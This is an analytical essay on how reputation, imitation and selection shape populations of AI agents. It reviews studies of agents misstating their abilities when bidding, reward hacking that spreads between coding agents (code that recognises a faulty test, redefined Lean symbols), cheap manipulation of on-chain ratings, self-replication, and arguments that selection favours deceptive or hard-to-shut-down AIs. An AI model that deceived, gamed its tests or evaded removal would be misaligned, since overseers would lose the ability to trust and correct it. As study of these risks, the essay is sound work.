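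Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001 between karma and followers. This conflicts with the 0.43 in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, a May 2026 paper that interprets karma as a robust sign of trust. The two studies used very different samples. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 108,490 agent profiles between 27 January and 9 March. The network study aimed for 10,000 posts but, because of limits on access to the site's data, ended up with 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. Its network density figures imply about 380 agents. It gives no collection dates, but it mentions Meta's purchase of the site, so it was finished after 10 March.

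Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.001 and 0.43, because a correlation of 0.43 in a random sample of 380 agents would have a margin of error of less than 0.1. The few accounts with extreme karma are a better explanation, because the usual correlation coefficient depends on squared distances from the average. An account with 235,000 karma counts about as much as 55,000 accounts with 1,000 karma. If a few such accounts had hardly any followers, they could hide a real relationship among ordinary agents, and a small sample might not include them. Both studies could check this by correlating the agents' ranks instead of their raw scores.

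The Passau result shows that raw karma is a poor guide to how active or widely followed an agent is across the whole site. But in a small sample of agents that were posting and commenting, those with more karma tended to have more followers (a correlation of 0.43). Trust could explain this, but so could account age or visibility. Neither study compared karma with how honestly agents behaved.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also give two values for the Gini coefficient of karma, which is 0 if every account has the same amount and close to 1 if one account has nearly everything. The value is 0.966 in the text and 0.935 in a chart and the summary. They may have calculated the two values from different sets of accounts, since leaving out agents with no karma lowers the coefficient. Karma is extremely concentrated either way, but this alone does not make it a bad reputation system. A few agents could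 hold most of the karma because they were the most reliable.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) tested this more directly. It took three comments from each of Moltbook's 5,000 most active commenters and had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate how trustworthy they were. The ratings had almost no correlation with karma (0.02) or upvotes (0.03). Median karma, which outliers barely affect, was 117 among agents with low ratings and 116 among those with high ratings.

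Three comments are a small sample of an agent's conduct, and errors in the model's ratings would weaken any correlation. The ratings also cover only what agents wrote, not whether they kept their promises. Even so, an agent that checked another agent's karma would have learned almost nothing about whether the model considered that agent's comments trustworthy. In the theory's terms, seeing a partner's karma barely raises q.

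### Registries and payment records

Agents that trade also have shared reputation registries. ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on public blockchains, launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate the agent without proving they have dealt with it. Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

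They traced the source of the first funds sent to each reviewer's address and flagged reviewers who shared a source. Some flags may be wrong, because two strangers could share a source if, for example, they withdrew money from the same exchange. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels as they moved from agent to agent, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing.

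| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Agents with a rating from an unflagged reviewer | 1,312 | 954 | 3,770 |
| The same, as a share of registered agents | 4.1% | 1.1% | 7.4% |

The last row allows a rough comparison with the theory. If agents chose partners at random from the registry and relied only on unflagged ratings, q could be no higher than 7.4% on Base. Helping would then be worthwhile only if its benefit were at least about 14 times its cost, or about 94 times on BNB Smart Chain. Real customers don't choose at random, and many registrations are placeholders that nobody could hire, so q may be higher among working agents. It may also be lower, because unflagged ratings can still be false, and at least 98.7% of ratings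 on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or task.

Xiong and colleagues also calculated how cheaply someone could change a score. If an agent has n ratings averaging m on a 100-point scale, raising the average to a target τ takes n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four perfect ratings to reach 90. The median agent needed only one, which cost $0.0027 on Base. The median agent there had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times as much.

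The registry doesn't enforce a 100-point scale. Some reviewers entered an agent's revenue in dollars in the field that others used for ratings. The most-rated agent has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

These results show that the registry's scores are unreliable, but Xiong and colleagues did not test whether highly rated agents got more work, and they did not follow copies of agents. Selection would favor agents whose owners buy ratings if customers rely on the scores, but not if customers ignore them.

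Payments are harder to fake than ratings if the money has to go to someone else. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, studied 66 million payments through x402, a system that lets agents pay for online services automatically. Between March and August 2026, 162,882 buyers spent a total of $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

Their method rates a new provider by following payments outward from providers the buyer already uses. Suppose a buyer has paid a weather service $4, and a second buyer has paid the same service $2 and a translation service $5. The connection between the first buyer and the translation service is then worth $2, the smallest of the three amounts. To fake such a connection, the translation service's owner would have to pay the weather service, which they do not control.

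In a test on 813 buyers, 23.6% next used the provider that the best version of this method ranked first. When providers were ranked by number of customers, the figure was 3.7%. In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings cost the targeted buyers 20% of their total spending, compared with 0.9% under a standard method that recommends what similar buyers use.

The buyers had not seen these ratings, so the test shows that past payments help predict later choices, not that reputation caused them. Two buyers may use the same services because they do the same kind of work. Ramji and colleagues did not measure the quality of the services or whether providers with good ratings lasted longer. Their records could help answer the second question, because they show when each provider stopped receiving payments.

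### Whether good records lead to copies

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied competition in which clients had no records to consult. In 50 invented scenarios, agents running on six models bid for contracts. Each bidder had a private description of its real abilities, costs and deadlines, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. Another copy of GPT-4o compared the bidders' statements with their private descriptions. After a bidding session, each agent reflected on it and rewrote its instructions once.

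When the instructions did not mention deception, the average win rate rose from 6% before the rewrite to 37% after it. The agents were already misstating their abilities before the rewrite, and rewriting made them do it somewhat more. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose from 88% to 94%, and the share of turns with deceptive content rose from 48% to 63%.

Deceptive claims per session rose only from 3.3 to 3.7, so extra lies probably do not explain a sixfold increase in wins. The rewritten bids may also have been more persuasive in other ways. When Ying and colleagues instead guided the rewriting toward honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. It still deceived, but in a smaller share of its turns.

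Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a rare alternative cannot spread once a population has adopted it. Their experiment did not test this. Each agent changed itself, losing bidders were not removed, and no agent copied the winners, so the change was learning, not selection among agents. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture the long-term effects of reputation. It kept no records, so q was zero, and the theory does not predict an advantage for honest bidders.

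In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market with both reputation and copying. Its 25 agents, five on each of five models, hired one another for tasks such as data analysis and document editing. A customer had to pay at least half the agreed price and, after inspecting the work, decided whether to pay the rest. Agents could see how fully others had paid. Every six rounds, the experimenters removed the poorest agent and copied the richest, and the copy inherited its model and skills.

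Agents that paid more fully as customers tended to end up richer, with a correlation of 0.438. Liu and colleagues conclude that the market gradually marginalized customers that underpaid. Reputation should produce this correlation, since paying in full would otherwise make an agent poorer. But payment history accounts for only about 19% of the variation in wealth, and the better payers may have run on models that also did better work. None of the reported comparisons hid the payment records, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reputation from that of ability.

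Copying also had little time to change the population, because the main runs lasted 24 rounds and allowed at most four replacements. When the experimenters replaced three agents every three rounds, work quality and the agents' wealth fell. Faster selection may have left agents too little time to benefit from a good record, though the replacements also interrupted trading relationships.

Researchers could test reputation directly by running the same market with accurate payment records, with no records, and with records shuffled among the agents. All the agents should use the same model and inherit instructions that differ only in how fully they tell the agent to pay. Researchers would also need a neutral control like the one in the simulated market. If reputation selects for fair payment, the instruction to pay in full should spread further with accurate records than in any of the other runs.

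## Testing whether coordination and imitation do the selecting

A good record helps an agent only if others consult it, but success can also spread without records. Groups of agents that coordinate may earn more and outlast groups that don't. Behavior can also spread through payoff-biased imitation, in which agents or their owners copy whatever is working for others. This doesn't require anyone to start or shut down an agent. If the owner of a failing agent switches to a more successful owner's model and instructions, a copy of the successful setup replaces a copy of the failing one.

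### The imitation rule

Simulations often use this rule for the probability that one user, i, copies another user, j, after comparing payoffs:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(πj − πi)))

πi and πj are the two users' payoffs, and β sets how strongly the difference between them affects p. If β is 0, p is one half regardless of the payoffs, so only drift remains. If β is very large, users almost always copy anyone who earned more and almost never copy anyone who earned less.

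Suppose Ana's assistant earns 0.3 and Ben's earns 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 1, Ana copies Ben with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.62. If Ben makes the comparison instead, he copies Ana with probability 0.38, even though her assistant earned less. With β = 4, the two probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

At β = 1, success only weakly influences who copies whom. If 512 users are split evenly between two setups whose payoffs differ by 0.1, the better setup gains about 1.2 percentage points per generation on average, while chance typically moves its share by about 1.9 points. The better setup prevails only because its average gains add up over many generations.

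### A simulation of 512 users

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this rule with β = 1 to 512 simulated users, each with an AI assistant. Each user had one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes. Users with the Collective attitude asked the model for, for example, an altruistic or prosocial strategy, while those with the Selfish attitude asked for an opportunistic or self-interested one. The model described its strategy in words and then turned it into a short program, which played the games without calling the model again.

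The programs played three games of 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, players keep one unit or contribute it, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute gets one more unit either way. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, which runs out if too many players take too much. Players could not communicate, and they saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

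In each generation, users played about four games in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with one random user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability p. The model and the attitude each also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Willis and colleagues ran every version 100 times, for 2,000 generations each time, and averaged the last 100 generations. In the table, welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100% at the highest.

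| Game | Group size | Collective users | Welfare | Most common setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, Selfish (38%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, Collective (43%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, Selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, Selfish (80%) |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, Selfish (38%) |

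If payoffs had made no difference, random changes would have kept the Collective share at about 50% on average. In groups of 64, the share ended far below that in all three games, and welfare collapsed. Welfare of 23% in the collective risk game is also a collapse, because a group in which nobody contributes still scores about 24%. The lowest possible total occurs when a group falls one contributor short.

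In this simulation, users do the selecting. The assistants never compare payoffs or copy one another, and their programs do not change between generations. A user who switches does not get the successful user's program but a new one drawn from those the same model wrote for the same attitude, because real users usually cannot see the strategy an assistant follows. The population becomes more selfish because users keep switching to whatever earned someone else more.

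The result therefore depends on how people choose. Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty, switching costs and any goal besides payoff, and they present the results as the direction of the pressure, not as a forecast. When they reduced β to 0.25, the Collective share in groups of 64 was between 23% and 36%, compared with between 3% and 6% at β = 4.

The attitudes users copy are also only loosely related to how their assistants behave. In the common pool game with groups of four, raising the imitation strength β to 4 cut the share of users with Collective assistants from 56% to 12%, yet welfare rose to 94%. Stronger imitation favored the Gemini model more than it favored the Selfish attitude. With β at 4, 87% of users had Selfish Gemini assistants, whose programs managed the shared stock well in small groups.

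### Whether coordinated groups had an advantage

Cooperation survived better in groups of four, and Willis and colleagues suggest group selection as the reason. A small group is more likely to consist by chance entirely of Collective users. If such groups do very well, their members may attract enough imitators to make up for the losses of Collective users in mixed groups.

A robustness check in the same study counts against this explanation. When users played 16 games per generation instead of four, lucky groupings should have mattered much less because each user's payoff averaged over more groups. But the Collective shares in groups of four hardly changed, going from 40%, 18% and 56% to 40%, 19% and 54%.

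One simpler explanation, at least for the public goods game, is that a player loses more by cooperating in a larger group. A player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64, so the net loss is nearly twice as large. It is also easier to respond to a defector in a small group. Each player has three opponents in a group of four and 63 in a group of 64, so in the larger group a single defection would barely affect a strategy that cooperates only while most others do.

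The simulation could not show whether coordinated groups outlast uncoordinated ones, because it broke up every group after each game. To test this, researchers would need lasting groups that can fail or be copied as a whole, and a comparison run in which members are shuffled between groups each generation. If coordinated groups have an advantage as groups, cooperation should spread further in the run where groups stay together.

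### Ten generations of a donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which agents inherited strategies instead of just a model and an attitude. Twelve agents on the same model each started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, they met in pairs, and one agent decided how much to give the other, which received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so cooperation had to rest on indirect reciprocity. Donors could see some of the recent donations made by the recipient and its earlier partners.

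The six richest agents survived to the next generation. The experimenters then created six new agents, showed each one the survivors' strategies and scores, and told it to modify those strategies into its own. Each run lasted ten generations, and they did five runs per model.

Agents' average wealth grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not grow reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined slightly with GPT-4o. In each model's best run, the share of resources that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation with Claude and 1.23% with Gemini, and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o.

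Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of the five runs. First-generation agents in those runs gave away 50 to 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity to become cooperative. Five runs are weak evidence for this, since the two failed runs would be the two least generous by chance one time in ten.

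The experiment also does not separate selection from bias in how the model rewrites strategies. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. That alone could move the two populations in opposite directions. In the best Claude run, the more generous agents survived in six generations out of ten, about what chance would give. Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral control to their own experiment to distinguish selection from this bias.

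Unlike the agents in the simulated market, these agents had been told that the best-performing half would survive, so they could also plan for it. The populations never competed with one another, so a cooperative Claude population could not replace a GPT-4o population even though it became much richer. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that in practice replacement would happen when users switch to agents that perform better, or when providers change the prompts or models of agents that perform badly.

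### How cheating spreads

A successful strategy may also be a form of cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code always failed that test, and the instructions forbade special tricks to pass it. Agents could still submit correct code or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. This is a form of reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

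Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of each member's code, with a label showing whether it had passed the tests and been accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that tempted one agent would probably tempt the next. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% without it. The share rose from 9% to 86% among agents on GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% among those on GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier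 Claude model copying cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the models' ranking may depend on the task.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous code of six neighbors, unlabeled. The planted agents included one that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted correct code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

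All of this spread occurred on one of Vaid's two problems. On the other, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though the networks contained a planted cheater, so seeing a cheat is not always enough to make agents cheat. Some of the cheating may also have been a response to failure. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record.

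### Contagion or selection

The spread of cheating is contagion if seeing a cheat makes agents cheat whether or not that cheat worked, and selection among methods if successful cheats spread further because they succeeded. Selection among agents cannot explain the spread in Vaid's experiments, because nobody removed or cloned agents according to their scores.

The labels give the best evidence on which process was at work. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents were more likely to copy a cheat that had succeeded, which is payoff-biased imitation, but many also cheated after seeing one that had failed.

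Agents may treat acceptance as permission to copy a method, and some cited it as such in their reasoning. But agents can also see in the record that a method passes the test, and can confirm this by running the visible tests themselves. An agent may therefore copy a rejected cheat because it still solves the immediate problem, a benefit that the label does not show.

Inheritance of cheating was weak once the original conversation ended. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap that could be due to chance. Cheating would have to pass between agents more reliably than it did through those notes to build up over generations.

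A shared library can be such a carrier. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes research agents that wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. One agent discovered that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof to a library, where other agents looked for good techniques and found the fraudulent proofs. Before long the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. This is closer to selection among methods, because only the proofs that the grader accepted stayed available for copying.

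It is harder to show that agents influenced one another at all outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board. The agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually receptive to what they read there. Vaid's networks avoid this problem because all the agents in them ran on the same model with the same instructions, and cheaters could not seek each other out.

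The same doubt applies to hostility on Moltbook. *MoltNet* found that 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. The hostile posts may have provoked the hostile comments, but divisive topics could also have produced both.

An experiment with four populations of agents, all using the same model and tasks, would separate these processes. The experimenters would copy the agents with the highest test scores in two populations and copy agents at random in the other two. In each pair, only one population's agents would see one another's work. If cheating rose where work was hidden and high scorers were copied, the cause would be selection among agents. If it rose where work was visible and copying was random, agents would be learning it from one another. Randomly labeling some of the visible examples of cheating as accepted and others as rejected would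 then show how much this imitation depends on whether the cheating appears to succeed.

### Weak ties on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook have far less contact with one another than the teammates in Vaid's experiments. Price and colleagues counted a one-way tie whenever one agent commented on another's post, and found that only 1.0% of ties were reciprocated. They treat this as a lower limit because their data included at most 100 comments per post. Li used the same definition over a longer period and found 1.09%, or 371 pairs of agents that had commented on each other's posts. *MoltNet* reports 2.9% for the first month. Li puts the usual figure for human social networks at 20 to 30%.

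These figures depend heavily on what counts as a tie. If Wren comments on Crow's post and Crow answers underneath, they have had an exchange, but Crow has not commented on one of Wren's posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) counted replies to both posts and comments, and its figure was 19.7%. That is below the 30 to 70% it gives for some human networks but far above 1%.

Newer data suggest that interaction has stayed mostly one-way. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook up to the end of July with six months of Reddit from 2008, when Reddit's users had just become able to create communities. Moltbook had fewer chains of conversation and more broadcast-like exchanges, in which one agent addresses many and gets no reply. Only 25% of its active agents had ever written a comment, compared with 41% of Reddit's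 active users. Moltbook's communities also differed less from one another in what their members posted about.

This makes selection among groups less likely, because such selection needs groups that differ and whose members affect one another's success. It affects imitation much less, because an agent can copy a post without interacting with its author.

Payoff-biased imitation requires some sign of what has succeeded, and agents on Moltbook often comment before there is one. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents were comments on posts that still had fewer than ten upvotes, and only 0.5% were on trending posts. This does not rule out copying, because agents may read popular posts without commenting. But in the Maryland study, Li and colleagues found that agents did not move toward even their own successful posts, which makes it less likely that they closely track what works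 for others.

### Agents that correct one another

Agents can also slow the spread of a behavior by objecting to it. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) searched 39,026 early posts for words that might prompt another agent to act, such as "run", "must" and "how to". Replies to the 18.4% of posts that contained such words were more likely to warn against something or call it unsafe. Across all posts, however, endorsements were more common than warnings, and most replies were neither.

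The word list includes words as ordinary as "do" and "use", so it does not measure danger. The replies may also be misclassified. For example, an agent that replies to a computer security post by agreeing that a practice is "risky" could count as enforcing a norm.

*Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society* (Manik and Wang, 2026), a second analysis of the same posts, used a longer list and scored how directive each post was. The odds of a corrective reply rose by 13.6% for each standard deviation in that score. This effect is small. If 10% of replies to an average post were corrective, about 11.2% of replies to a post one standard deviation more directive would be.

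Manik and Wang's data give little sign that the corrections changed anything. Directive language declined in most of the 32 threads where they could compare comments before and after the first correction. But they had selected threads whose earlier comments contained such language, so some decline was likely even without a correction. They also found no statistically significant change in the corrected agents' later posts. The data do not show whether any agent carried out the instructions.

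Vaid's experiments show that corrections can work if they come early enough. When a teammate's cheat had no label, an honest agent's warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Once the cheat had been labeled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

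The placement of the warning also mattered. When an honest agent left its objection as a note above its own code in the shared record, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note. Warnings on Moltbook are comments under a post, so an agent that acts on the post without opening the comments will miss them.

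## Judging who controls copying and removal

Votes, records and imitation lead to selection among agents only if someone or something copies the successful agents or removes the others. At present, a person usually does this. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about how much protection human control gives. Some expect competition to push people into favoring harmful agents. Others compare the process to dog breeding, in which breeders mostly get the animals they want.

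### From competition to selfish agents

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument that selection will produce harmful AI. The argument begins with economic and military competition. Suppose a company's AI has written good advertisements for a year under close supervision. The company can save money by checking its work less and giving it broader goals, and perhaps access to a bank account or control over other AIs. Rivals then have to do the same or lose business.

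These AIs meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary because customers adapt them to different tasks. New versions resemble old ones, even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse architectures, data and training environments. And customers adopt some versions more than others.

Hendrycks then asks which traits would spread. An AI can spread by being useful, or by only seeming useful if users can't tell the difference. An AI that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a company's operations depend on it, will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Weak rules can also help an AI spread. If one company instructs its AI never to break the law and another instructs its AI not to get caught, the second AI has every option the first has and more.

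Animals evolve to help others mainly when the others are relatives or likely to return the favor. Hendrycks expects neither condition to hold between people and far more capable AIs, and concludes that the most influential AIs will be selfish.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "selfish". Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI that takes over a worker's job is selfish by this definition. Customers clearly favor AIs that are selfish in this sense, but it doesn't follow that they favor AIs that lie or resist shutdown. In an appendix, Hendrycks accepts that selfishness need not involve seeking power or self-preservation, because both can reduce fitness. Each harmful trait therefore needs its own evidence. There is some for deception, since in the experiments described earlier, training models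 to persuade an audience made them invent more facts. For resistance to shutdown, Hendrycks relies mainly on comparing an AI that is easy to switch off with one that is not.

Hendrycks also anticipates the objection that people, not nature, choose which AIs to copy. He replies in the appendix that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so the distinction between artificial and natural selection is of little use.

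### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that this distinction is crucial to which traits evolve. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Dog breeders have had much more control, favoring meek and obedient dogs and killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Dogs have met Lewontin's conditions throughout, yet many breeds are the opposite of selfish.

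AI models are domesticated in the same sense. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich claim that the results depend on what the breeders want, so domestication doesn't by itself make AI safe. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AIs to kill.

To show that competition need not override those wishes, they point to aviation and nuclear power, both of which became safer while companies and countries competed. Airlines had good reason to avoid accidents. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy.

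But a plane crash is public and expensive for the airline, while the owner of an agent that invents a figure in a report may never lose anything by it. In the simulated market, the experimenters controlled all copying and removal and nobody wanted wrong answers, yet the agents' accuracy collapsed once tokens had a price. Those agents became unreliable rather than selfish, so the result doesn't contradict Boudry and Friederich's main claim. Still, breeders get what they want only if they can observe it and they reward it. Boudry and Friederich accept part of this, noting that crop breeders worked for centuries without understanding genetics and that some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

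They also consider an AI that works out how people are selecting it and hides its motives. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to build up selfishness gradually, designers would have to miss it or fail to correct it for many generations. This is a good answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing. It is less reassuring if training produces some deceptive behavior by accident and people then keep the systems that hide it best.

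### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their abstract, as it appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

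In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses Tierra, a computer simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody ranks the programs, and parasites have evolved among them. Tierra is an ecosystem, though it is confined to a sandbox.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a disputed case. It keeps an archive of coding agents, selects one, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the result. The three researchers think such systems are moving toward the ecosystem scenario, because the search is open-ended and the agents improve their own ability to write code. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

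Both descriptions are partly right, because control over selection and control over variation are separate. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models them separately. In its model, people determine fitness by deciding which systems get computing power, but the systems design their descendants, so people can choose only among the variants the systems produce.

The three researchers have two main objections to the comparison with domestication. One is that animal breeders selected traits, such as fur color or the taste of milk, that did not affect their control over the animals. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, developers will instead select for cognitive ability, which could help AIs deceive people and escape.

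Boudry answers that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may be able to send messages, run commands and rent servers. The original contrast with animals is also too simple, because AI developers train models to be obedient, much as breeders selected dogs for obedience. Neither analogy can settle the main question, which is whether obedience keeps up with ability.

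The other objection is that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights or an agent template. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform may later favor agents that attract engagement or get past its filters. The three researchers see this as closer to ecology than to farming. Boudry responds that selection by many people is still breeding, as when medieval farmers produced crop varieties through many separate decisions, often unconscious ones. Boudry also argues that varied human preferences make it less likely that all AIs will evolve in one harmful direction.

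This reply makes domestication much less reassuring, because Boudry and Friederich's argument relied on selectors with foresight. People who select unconsciously may get something none of them wanted. For example, rice farmers who weeded by hand removed the barnyard grass they could recognize. Over many generations, this selected for grass that looked like rice and was therefore harder to weed out.

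The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from how easily AIs can borrow from one another. Boudry and Friederich think that borrowing tangles the lines of descent and so makes the process less Darwinian. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains why the April paper treats it as a danger. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up genes from other lineages, and a language model might similarly work out which ability it needs to survive and find code that provides it. Such borrowing can make a useful trait spread faster, even though it makes ancestry harder to trace.

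### The July exchange

Boudry condensed these arguments into a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. In *Reply to Boudry*, which the journal published in July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle. They think regulators should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because the possible harms include the collapse of human society.

Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to genetically modified crops delayed the use of rice enriched with vitamin A. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem.

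Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding can go wrong because people can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, and rare catastrophic failures may not show up in tests. By a standard statistical rule, a system that passes n independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could be one in 1,000, so a million runs a day would produce up to 1,000 failures a day. Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by their appearance and behavior. They did, but a dog's faults affect far fewer situations each day than the faults of an AI that runs a million times.

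Boudry argues that a deployed language model has nothing at stake in deception, because its future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone. Whether that is true depends on the platform. On EvoMap, a solution could be promoted by passing a test that checked nothing. If agents had then copied the promoted solutions, empty tests would have spread even if no model had a motive to deceive.

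Müller and colleagues cite two experiments to show that the danger is close. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and in the other, they exploited security flaws to copy themselves to other machines. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution, but think the abilities could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. Such experiments show that a system can copy itself, but a lineage lasts only if its copies also keep finding computers and money and make copies of their own.

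Ramsey and Tao, writing in *Philosophy of Science* in 2026, hold that selfishness is not the source of the danger, although most of this debate treats it as the outcome to fear. The token market is consistent with their view, since its agents became useless without pursuing any interests. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence, and warns that an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert resources that people need. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness doesn't require intention, so it would include the virus, and part of the disagreement is therefore about the word. The disagreement still has a practical consequence, because testing each agent for selfish motives could miss a population that does harm simply by growing. In that case, it would matter more who can limit the population's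 size.

### Whether control has to be perfect

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete", because imperfect control favors whatever can escape it. A small calculation supports this reasoning but does not show that control must be perfect.

Suppose there are 100 self-copying agents, 90 ordinary and 10 of a stealthier variant, and each starts an average of 0.2 working copies a month. The companies that host them find and shut down 40% of the ordinary agents each month but only 10% of the stealthy ones. The ordinary agents then decline by 20% a month while the stealthy ones grow by 10%. After ten months only about 36 agents are left, and the companies may think their removals are working. After two years there are about 99 again, nearly all of them stealthy.

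If the companies could shut down 25% of the stealthy agents each month, that variant would decline as well. The companies therefore have to remove every variant faster than it multiplies. This is demanding, but it doesn't require catching every agent, just as health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. A new variant could evade the controls before the old ones have disappeared, so removing agents only slightly faster than they multiply would not be safe for long.

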